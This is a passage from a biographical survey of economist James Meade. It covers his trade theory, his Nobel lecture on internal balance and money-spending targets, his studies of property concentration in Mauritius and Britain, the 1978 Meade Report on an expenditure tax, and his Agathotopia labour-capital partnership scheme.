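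Suppose the Dutch make a coat for 110 and the Belgians can make it for 100. A customs union that lets the Dutch buy the Belgian coat without a tariff saves 10 of resources, which economists call trade creation. Now suppose an outside country can make the coat for 90. With a Dutch tariff of 20 on all foreign coats, the outsider's coat costs 110 in the shops and the Belgian one 120. After the union the Belgian coat costs only 100, so the Dutch switch to it from the outsider's. Buyers save 10, but the Dutch government loses 20 in tariff revenue, and the coat now takes 100 of resources to make instead of 90. This switch to a higher-cost producer is called trade diversion. Whether a union does good depends on which effect is larger.

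Meade applied this to Britain's debate about joining the European Economic Community. He favoured joining if the Community was going to be "liberal, outward-looking", but not if it would be a "tight, parochial European bloc". He sent the same advice privately to Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader. He later felt that Britain's terms of entry had been unfair to Australia and New Zealand.

### The Phillips machine

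Meade's students at the LSE included Richard Cooper, Max Corden, Peter Kenen and Robert Mundell, who later created much of modern international economics. He also helped start the career of Bill Phillips, a former hydraulic engineer studying sociology at the LSE. Phillips wanted to build a machine in which flowing water represented the money moving around an economy, and he tried to interest several professors in it. Meade, who made mechanical toys for his children, listened and arranged for Phillips to demonstrate the machine at Lionel Robbins's seminar.

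Meade had hoped to use Phillips's machine for calculations, but it proved more useful for teaching. By connecting one machine for Britain to another for America, he could show students how each country's policies disturbed the other's economy. Phillips also wrote two articles that treated economic management as a problem in control engineering. Engineers need to know whether a system settles down after a disturbance or keeps swinging. Meade's 1951 model could not show this because it compared equilibria without tracing the path between them.

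### The Nobel lecture

Meade was chairing a committee on the British tax system when he won the 1977 prize. He shared it with Ohlin for their "pathbreaking contribution to the theory of international trade and international capital movements", according to the Nobel Prize's *James E. Meade* page. Meade used his Nobel lecture, *The Meaning of "Internal Balance"* (1977), to correct what he saw as a mistake in *The Balance of Payments*.

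Meade had used "internal balance" to cover both full employment and stable prices, because he assumed that money wages would change only slowly. He knew that unions might push wages up at full employment, but had "simply hoped" that this could be avoided. By the 1970s it was clear that it could not. If a government uses demand management to secure full employment and the exchange rate to secure external balance, it has no tool left to control inflation. He therefore added wage-fixing as a third tool and changed the purpose of demand management.

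| Tool | Aim in 1951 | Aim in 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand management | Full employment | Steady growth of total money incomes |
| Wage-fixing | Not used | Full employment |
| Exchange rate | External balance | External balance |

Meade suggested that total money incomes, and so total money spending, should grow by about 5 per cent a year. If wages and prices rise by 2 per cent, output can grow by about 3 per cent. If they rise by 5 per cent, output cannot grow at all, and if they rise by 8 per cent, it has to fall by nearly 3 per cent. The government would not increase spending to pay for large wage rises, so those who set wages would be responsible for employment.

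Meade thought it would be "very dangerous" to aim at stable prices rather than at a target for money spending. When oil becomes more expensive, for example, a government can keep average prices from rising only by forcing down other costs, which might require a deep recession. With a spending target, prices can rise somewhat and output falls less.

Charles Bean, then the Bank of England's chief economist, identified another advantage of a target for money spending in *"The Meaning of Internal Balance" Thirty Years On* (2007). If a government aims for more output than the economy can sustain, inflation will keep accelerating. If it makes the same mistake when setting a target for money spending, inflation will be higher than intended but will not keep rising. This addresses the weakness of Meade's earlier schemes, which depended on a guess about the normal rate of unemployment.

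Wages were the hard part. Meade rejected government-set wages as too authoritarian, and he rejected a national bargain between employers and unions because it might leave weaker groups with low pay or no jobs. He doubted that competition alone could work, because some industries have few employers and workers have a strong need to organise. He liked worker-run firms but thought the model suited only small businesses.

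The remaining option was arbitration, in which either side in a dispute, or the government, could ask an impartial tribunal to set the wage, mainly according to whether the industry was short of workers. Anyone who took industrial action against the award would lose some financial privileges and legal immunities. Meade did not think workers would accept this unless taxes and social security ensured a fair distribution of income. He admitted that the idea might be "an optimist's utopian fantasy".

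### Rerunning history

When Meade gave the lecture to Cambridge's student economics society, a research student named David Vines asked whether the plan was dynamically stable. Policies take effect with a delay, so a government might overcorrect in one direction and then the other, making the swings larger. Meade took the question seriously, and it led to more than a decade of research and four books.

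The researchers "reran history" by putting Meade's policy rules into computer models of the British economy and calculating what would have happened. In *Demand Management* (1983), Meade, Vines and Jan Maciejowski varied taxes to keep money spending near its target and used monetary policy to steer the exchange rate. Atkinson and Weale write that the aim was to show that workable rules could be designed. But the simulations assumed that policymakers could set the wage rate to produce high employment. They tested whether the plan would work after a successful wage reform, but could not show that unions and employers would accept one.

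Meade and his colleagues then revised their models so that consumers and investors tried to anticipate future policy. Meade wanted rules that worked whether or not people understood them. He also stopped treating the trade balance as an aim in itself, because money could now move easily between countries, and adopted a target for national saving instead.

These changes led him to revise a central part of the lecture. In 1977 he had wanted to match each tool to one aim so that voters could tell who was responsible for what, even though control engineers would use all the tools together. By the last of the four books, in 1989, he and his colleagues were using taxes and interest rates jointly to manage both money spending and national saving, and they found that this could reduce swings in the exchange rate.

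Meade combined the two halves of the programme in his last book, *Full Employment Regained?* (1995). He argued that full employment was possible if governments managed money spending and reformed wage-setting. He acknowledged that many of the new jobs would be badly paid, so the state would have to supplement people's incomes in other ways.

### What later policy adopted

Governments adopted the broad division of tasks Meade had proposed. By 2007, according to Bean, economists generally agreed that demand management should control inflation and that labour market reforms should raise employment. Vines, in *James Meade* (2007), gives Meade a role in creating the inflation-targeting system Britain used in the 1990s.

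Central banks did not adopt the target for money spending. At least 22 of them had inflation targets in 2007, and Bean knew of none that had ever formally targeted money spending. He gave two main reasons. Figures for total spending arrive late, and statisticians often revise them. The public also understands inflation better, so an inflation target has more influence on the wages and prices people set.

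Bean also argued that the difference is smaller than it looks, because central banks allow inflation to miss its target for a while if correcting it quickly would harm output. In a standard model, the best policy that a central bank can commit to is:

π = −(λ/κ) × Δ*x*

Here π is the gap between inflation and its target, Δ*x* is the change in output relative to its sustainable level, λ is the weight the bank gives to steady output, and κ measures how strongly output affects inflation. If λ and κ are equal, then π + Δ*x* = 0, so any extra inflation is matched by an equal loss of output growth. If sustainable output also grows at a constant rate, this is the same as keeping money spending growing steadily. There is no particular reason for λ and κ to be equal, but the result shows how close a flexible inflation target can come to what Meade wanted. Bean spoke just before the financial crisis,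 after fifteen unusually calm years, so his evidence does not show how either target performs in a severe slump.

Meade's wage tribunals never became the basis of British pay policy. Union membership fell from nearly 60 per cent of workers in 1979 to around 30 per cent in 2007, and Britain reduced unemployment mainly through competition, which he had thought insufficient. Some smaller European countries succeeded with national wage bargains, which he had rejected. He was right that labour market institutions mattered, but he underestimated how many kinds of institution could work.

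His view of central banks also differed from later policy. In the Nobel lecture he had called an independent monetary authority perhaps "the best compromise", but he had already seen a difficulty with it. If oil producers raised their prices and lent the extra money back to the country buying the oil, people there would have less to spend on other goods. The government could make up for this by cutting taxes, which would protect living standards but leave the country with growing debts to the oil producers. Alternatively, lower interest rates could encourage investment, giving the country new equipment to set against its debts. Both policies could keep total spending on target, but they would leave future citizens with very different amounts of wealth. Meade thought an elected government should make this kind of choice.

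By the end of his life Meade was, in Atkinson and Weale's words, a "trenchant critic" of making central banks independent of those who set taxes and spending. He set out the problem in his last journal article, written with Weale in 1995. Two years later the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Bean thinks Meade would have approved, because the Chancellor still sets the inflation target and the Treasury can plan its budget knowing how the Bank will respond. This arrangement reduces the risk that the Bank and the Treasury will work against each other. But the Bank has no duty to consider how much the country saves, and the two institutions still make their decisions separately, which was Meade's main objection.

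## Who should own property and what should be taxed: Cambridge, the Meade Report and the last books

In 1957 Meade succeeded Dennis Robertson, with whom he had studied in 1930–31, as Professor of Political Economy at Cambridge. He gave his inaugural lecture on inflation, although prices were rising by less than 4 per cent a year. According to *James Edward Meade*, he proposed an independent Stabilisation Commission to work beside an independent Bank of England, with a secretariat to coordinate both with the Treasury. He later turned against independent central banks but continued to support coordination.

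Cambridge's professor traditionally lectured to second-year students on the principles of economics, and Meade turned his lectures into a four-volume *Principles of Political Economy*. He began with *The Stationary Economy* in 1965 and followed it with *The Growing Economy* in 1968. *The Controlled Economy* came out in 1971, and he finished the series with *The Just Economy* in 1976. Atkinson and Weale find much more original work in the second volume than in the first. In it Meade showed that parents who care about their children may build up so much capital that every generation could consume more if people saved less. Few economists noticed. By the last volume, Meade sensed that no single author could keep up with the whole subject.

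Meade gave up the chair in 1968, several years before the statutory retirement age. The faculty had split between mainstream economists and those later called Post-Keynesians, and he found their quarrels extremely depressing. He kept writing, mostly about a problem that had come to occupy him at Cambridge: a wage low enough for employers to hire everyone may leave most of a country's income to its property owners.

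### Mauritius

Meade saw an extreme form of this problem in 1960, when he led a mission to Mauritius, then a British colony in the Indian Ocean. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), he described an island that earned 99 per cent of its export income from sugar. A few families, mainly of French origin, owned the sugar factories and most of the best land. Eliminating malaria in 1946–47 had cut the death rate from about 44 to 14 per thousand, while the birth rate stayed the same. Meade calculated that the workforce would grow by half in fifteen years.

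Wages affected how many of these people could find work. Estates could weed the cane by hand or with herbicides, and the port could have dockers load sugar in bags or install machinery to load it in bulk. The cheaper method depended on the wage. Between 1956 and 1959 the unions had pushed up sugar wages by some 45 per cent while the cost of living stayed constant. They had good reason to want a share of the estates' profits, but higher wages encouraged employers to use fewer workers.

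The difficulty arises because an extra worker can add much less than the average worker produces. Suppose ten workers on an estate produce 100 sacks of sugar and an eleventh would add only 2. The owner will hire the eleventh only if the wage is no more than 2 sacks. If all eleven earn that wage, they receive 22 of the 102 sacks and the owner keeps 80. If a country were so overcrowded that an extra worker would add nothing, full employment would require a wage of zero. Meade wrote that in Mauritius this would give nearly all the national income to a few "sugar barons".

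The island later did far better than these arguments might suggest. In *Mauritius*, Frankel (2016) calls it an African success story. Economists disagree about the reasons. According to *The Mauritian Success Story and its Lessons*, openness to trade and foreign investment at best partly explains the growth since the mid-1970s. Good institutions explain more, and the way Mauritians managed their diversity may also have helped.

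Meade underestimated what Mauritius could achieve, but part of his advice proved sound. He had urged the island to import raw materials and export manufactured goods, as Hong Kong did, and in 1970 it passed a law creating a zone for export factories. He had thought such factories would need cheap labour at first, so their success does not show that the conflict over wages was imaginary.

### Automation and the owners of machines

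In his 1964 book, based on lectures in Stockholm, Meade asked whether automation could create the same conflict in a rich country. New machines would raise output per worker but might reduce what an additional worker could add. Wages would then fall behind output, or even fall outright. Meade thought people should ask what would happen if "practically the whole of the output goes to a few property owners", rather than the usual question of what everyone would do with their leisure. He imagined a few multi-millionaires employing everyone else as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids, and called this the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise".

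He used British figures for 1959 to show how much depends on labour's share, the part of personal income that comes from earnings. The 5 per cent of people with the highest incomes received about 66 per cent of all income from property but only 17 per cent of all earnings. If *q* is labour's share, their share of total income is:

66% × (1 − *q*) + 17% × *q*

| Labour's share | Top 5 per cent's income from property | Top 5 per cent's income from earnings | Their share of all income |
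|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 9.9% | 14.5% | 24% |
| 75% | 16.5% | 12.8% | 29% |

If labour's share falls by ten points, the top 5 per cent therefore gain another five points of total income, even if property becomes no more concentrated. The estimate is rough, because property income was only 7 per cent of personal income in tax returns, and Meade had to add items such as the profits that companies kept for their shareholders to reach about 16 per cent. He also counted the return on education as earnings, although he regarded education as a kind of capital.

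Meade compared four ways of protecting workers.

| Remedy | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Trade union state | Unions or laws raise wages | Employers offer fewer jobs |
| Welfare state | Taxes on high incomes pay for benefits | High tax rates weaken incentives, and property stays concentrated |
| Property-owning democracy | Citizens own more equal amounts of private property | Total saving may fall |
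| Socialist state | The state owns property and shares out the income | Citizens lose the security of owning property |

If unions raised wages only in automated industries, the workers shut out of those industries would compete for jobs elsewhere and drive down pay. If high wages applied everywhere, some people would have no work at all. Sharing out the available hours would be fairer, but it would stop people from providing services that other workers wanted to buy.

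Meade preferred the welfare state to this because it lets wages fall far enough for everyone to find work, and then tops up low incomes. But he objected that a person who lives on benefits still has to satisfy an employer or a public official, while someone with property can refuse both for a time. In a *property-owning democracy*, where private property is spread widely among citizens, everyone would have some of this independence. People could choose to act, paint or write for a modest living, and unpleasant jobs would have to pay well.

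A socialist state could achieve the same spread of income by paying a social dividend, the equal payment to every citizen that Meade had first proposed in the 1930s. He distinguished managing property from owning it. British public authorities managed property worth £21,000 million, or 42 per cent of the country's £50,000 million total, but they owed £28,000 million, so their net wealth was minus £7,000 million. The state ran a large part of the economy but received no net income from it. Meade wanted the state to use budget surpluses to pay off this debt and then buy income-earning assets, which it could do without running more industries.

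He did not want the state to own everything, because people value the security of having savings. He thought the best mixture lay somewhere between the two extremes, but admitted he could not say where. Leaving the question open seems reasonable, since the answer depends on how much people value independence as well as on how they respond to taxes.

### How fortunes grow

To spread property more widely, Meade first needed to explain why it was so concentrated. In 1960 the richest 1 per cent of people in Britain owned 42 per cent of personal wealth, and the richest 5 per cent owned 75 per cent. He began with the rate at which a fortune grows:

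growth rate = *S* × (*E* + *V* × *K*) ÷ *K*

Here *K* is the size of the fortune, *E* is what its owner earns from work, *V* is the rate of return and *S* is the share of income saved. The figures below are invented to show how these influences combine.

| Owner | Property | Earnings | Return | Share saved | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New saver | £1,000 | £1,000 | 3% | 10% | 10.3% |
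| Settled household | £20,000 | £1,000 | 3% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Millionaire | £1,000,000 | £10,000 | 6% | 40% | 2.8% |

A new saver's property grows fastest because earnings are large compared with it, which is why inequality cannot increase without limit. But a millionaire's property grows faster than a settled household's, because the millionaire gets a better return and can save more. Meade had strong evidence that large properties in Britain earned higher returns than small ones.

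Inheritance then passes these differences on, and the rich tend to marry the rich. If people married at random, the heirs to the largest fortunes would usually marry someone with less, and each generation would be more equal than the last. Meade returned to the subject in a 1973 lecture and traced how genes, education, property, social contacts and luck shape a man called Tom Jones. Atkinson and Weale report that his diagram had 36 connections, or 72 once Tom married Mary Smith, and that he drew it on wallpaper.

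His favoured remedy was a tax on people who receive gifts and inheritances. Britain taxed the whole estate of someone who died, at rates up to 80 per cent, so the tax was the same whether the money went to one heir or a hundred. Owners could avoid it by giving their wealth away while they were alive. Meade wanted to record everything a person received in gifts and inheritances over a lifetime and raise the rate as the total grew. Owners would then have a reason to leave money to people who had inherited little, and people who became rich through their own work would pay no extra.

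The rest of his programme included help for small savers, more equal education, an annual wealth tax to fund the budget surpluses, and a eugenic proposal. Meade wanted to make contraception easily available to everyone and give high earners a tax advantage for having children, so that people with low earning capacity would have relatively fewer. He ruled out compulsion. On his own evidence, the eugenic proposal was the weakest part of the programme. It assumed that parents pass on earning ability through their genes to an important degree, but he acknowledged "almost complete ignorance" about how the children of rich and poor property owners compared, and printed a table with question marks in place of the missing figures.

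Wealth became much less concentrated over the next thirty years, although governments did not adopt most of his proposals. Chick (2018), in *Incentives, inequality and taxation*, puts the richest 1 per cent's share of marketable wealth at 17 per cent in 1991 and 23 per cent in 2001. The definitions may differ from Meade's, but the fall from 42 per cent is large. Chick suggests that wider income gaps, rising share prices and the housing boom contributed to the later increase. These figures do not test Meade's conditional forecast about wages. He said that automation could reduce labour's share, but thought it might not.

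The American philosopher John Rawls took the term "property-owning democracy" from Meade in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls later contrasted it with a welfare state that leaves a small group in control of the economy and then helps those who do badly. He thought a just society should instead spread property and education widely from the start.

### The Meade Report

In 1975 Meade began chairing a committee on the British tax system. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research body founded in 1969, set it up after ministers rejected calls for a Royal Commission. The committee's younger members included the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. It published *The Structure and Reform of Direct Taxation*, usually known as the Meade Report, on 26 January 1978.

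Governments had changed one tax after another without considering how they fitted together, and inflation of about 25 per cent in 1975 had made the results worse. The highest rate of income tax was 83 per cent, and a 15 per cent surcharge on investment income brought the maximum to 98 per cent. Tax treatment also varied widely between forms of saving. Chick (2013) explains in *Reforming the structure of direct taxation* that money paid into a pension was free of tax, while money put into a building society account was not.

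The committee's main proposal was an *expenditure tax*, a personal tax on what someone consumes in a year. The taxpayer would not have to keep receipts from shops. Suppose someone earns £30,000 in wages, sells shares for £5,000 and puts £8,000 into savings. Consumption must be the remainder:

£30,000 + £5,000 − £8,000 = £27,000

Taxing this amount removes a penalty on saving. Suppose the tax rate is 50 per cent and savings earn 10 per cent. Under an income tax, someone who earns £100 can spend £50 now, or save it and spend £52.50 next year after paying tax on the interest. Under an expenditure tax, the same person can save the whole £100, take out £110 next year, pay half in tax and spend £55, which is the full 10 per cent more than the £50 they could have spent now.

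The tax also covers people who live on inherited capital. Someone with no income who sells £40,000 of shares and spends the money would pay tax on all of it. An income tax would leave most of it untaxed. Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist, had argued for such a tax in *An Expenditure Tax* (1955), and he wrote to Meade that he found the committee's support "very gratifying". Keynes had thought the idea perhaps sound in theory but impossible in practice.

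Under a two-tier version of the expenditure tax, everyone would pay a basic rate, and people who spent above a certain level would also pay a surcharge. The committee expected the change from income tax to take about ten years. It also proposed a matching tax on companies, based on the money flowing in and out. In one form, a firm that sells goods for £100, spends £60 on wages and materials and buys a £30 machine pays tax on £10. The firm deducts the whole cost of the machine at once, so the tax does not discourage investments that would just break even.

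For inherited wealth, the committee developed Meade's 1964 idea into a tax that also depended on the recipient's age. According to Chick's *Taxing wealth*, recipients would pay in advance for the years until they reached 85, and would get part of the tax back if they passed the wealth on sooner. Someone who inherited at 45 would pay for forty years, and could reclaim the tax for the last twenty if they gave everything away at 65. Families would no longer save tax by leaving property directly to grandchildren. Unlike an annual tax on all wealth, this tax would not fall on savings that people had built up themselves.

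### What governments took from it

The Inland Revenue, which collected the taxes, wrote a 79-page analysis of the expenditure tax. It dismissed the report, remarking that "its original proposals are not practicable, and its practicable proposals are not original". It also argued that many inconsistencies in the tax system were deliberate because they reflected political compromises. This was a serious point, since any new system would face similar pressures, but it did not justify the particular compromises Britain had reached.

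Treasury officials were more sympathetic. They thought it easy to do a "hatchet job" on a theoretical study, but agreed that the system urgently needed reform. They worried that the committee had said too little about how an expenditure tax would affect people's willingness to work, but saw substantial benefits in adopting its principles gradually.

Meade presented the proposals to Conservative MPs on 22 November 1977. He afterwards wrote to Geoffrey Howe, who would soon be Chancellor, that their "unmitigated hostility" had surprised him. Howe replied that the MPs disliked replacing familiar taxes with complicated new ones. Chick argues that the disagreement went deeper, because the party was determined not to increase taxes on capital. Labour had also struggled with taxing capital. In 1975 a parliamentary committee on a wealth tax produced five rival drafts, and the government postponed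 the tax.

The Conservatives won the 1979 election and adopted much of what the committee had said about incentives and saving. They cut the top rate of income tax to 60 per cent in 1979 and 40 per cent in 1988, well below the 70 per cent the committee had favoured. They introduced tax-free schemes for shares in 1987 and for cash savings in 1991. They also relied more on value added tax (VAT), a tax on sales. VAT provided about 10 per cent of tax receipts in 1978–79 and 22 per cent in 2015–16, while the share from income tax fell from 39 to 32 per cent.

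It is hard to say how much of this was due to the report. The Treasury was already planning to cut income tax and raise VAT, and Kay remarked that people barely mentioned the report in the 1979 campaign. The result also differed from Meade's plan, since an expenditure tax can charge heavy spenders a higher rate, but VAT cannot because retailers do not know how much a customer spends in a year. Governments gave savers relief without the tax on inheritance that was meant to accompany it. Britain continued to tax estates, but in 2009–10 inheritance tax fell on only 3 per cent of them and raised less than 0.5 per cent of revenue.

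In 2011 a second committee, under the economist James Mirrlees, published the Mirrlees Review. In its preface, the Institute for Fiscal Studies accepts that the tax system had moved towards Meade's recommendations in some important respects, but says it still lacks a coherent design. The review's proposal on saving differed somewhat from that of Meade's committee. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Mirrlees Review of tax system recommends radical changes*, the review would exempt the normal return on savings and tax anything above it. If the normal return were 3 per cent, an investor who made 8 per cent would pay tax on the other 5. Like Meade's committee, Mirrlees and his colleagues preferred to tax transfers of wealth rather than its ownership.

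The expenditure tax still has supporters. In *Fairer Taxation* (2022), Bhattacharjee, Pabst and colleagues simulated replacing Britain's income and consumption taxes with a single tax on personal consumption. In their preferred version, people paid nothing on the first £100 they spent each week and 78 per cent on the rest. In the simulation, poorer households saved more, and people between 25 and 55 worked about an hour and a half more. The transition would be difficult because people who had already paid income tax on their savings would pay again when they spent them. Voters might also reject a 78 per cent rate, even if it replaced several other taxes.

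### Agathotopia

In *Agathotopia* (1989) Meade combined his proposals for work, property and income in a fable. A traveller looking for Utopia, the perfect place, instead finds Agathotopia, a good place whose people do not claim to be perfect. They pursue their own interests, so their institutions have to work without relying on unusual generosity.

Firms there are partnerships between workers and investors. Meade had studied a proposal by the American economist Martin Weitzman to pay workers a share of their firm's income instead of a fixed wage. Meade thought it would encourage firms to hire but discourage them from investing, because workers would take part of the return on any new machine. To solve this, he proposed that firms issue capital shares to investors and labour shares to workers, with the same dividend on both. A firm would issue more capital shares to add a machine and more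 labour shares to hire a worker.

Suppose a firm has an income of £1,000,000 and 1,000 shares. Each share pays £1,000, and a worker with 30 labour shares receives £30,000. A new worker would add £20,000 to the firm's income.

| Shares given to the new worker | Income per share | Effect on existing members |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | £1,005 | Gain |
| 20 | £1,000 | No change |
| 30 | £990 | Loss |

The partners will hire the newcomer for fewer than 20 shares, so the firm creates a job that equal pay would have prevented. P2P Foundation's *James Meade's Proposals for Labor–Capital Partnership* explains that workers and investors also have less to fight about, because any decision that raises one group's dividend raises the other's.

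The share system solves the hiring problem in theory, but only if existing workers accept unequal pay. A newcomer may earn half as much as a colleague doing the same job, which could cause resentment. The system may also give workers little reason to work harder, since someone with 30 of the 1,000 shares receives only 3 per cent of any extra income their effort brings in. Atkinson and Weale consider it open to debate whether the scheme gives people the right incentives, and point to discussions by the economists Frank Hahn and Amartya Sen.

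Because labour incomes in Agathotopia rise and fall with the firm's performance, everyone also receives a social dividend. Meade argued that this could make low-paid work more attractive than ordinary benefits do. If an unemployed person receives £100 a week in benefits that stop when he takes a job paying £120, working leaves him only £20 better off. If the £100 were unconditional and his wage were taxed at 50 per cent, he would gain £60.

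Other people would have to pay for this through higher taxes. A dividend equal to 30 per cent of average income costs 30 per cent of all income, less whatever the state saves on the benefits it replaces. Meade would have abolished tax-free allowances and raised the rate of income tax, but Atkinson and Weale question whether voters would accept the rate needed for an adequate payment. Income from publicly owned property could reduce these taxes, as Meade had argued in 1964, but the state would first have to run budget surpluses for many years to acquire the property.
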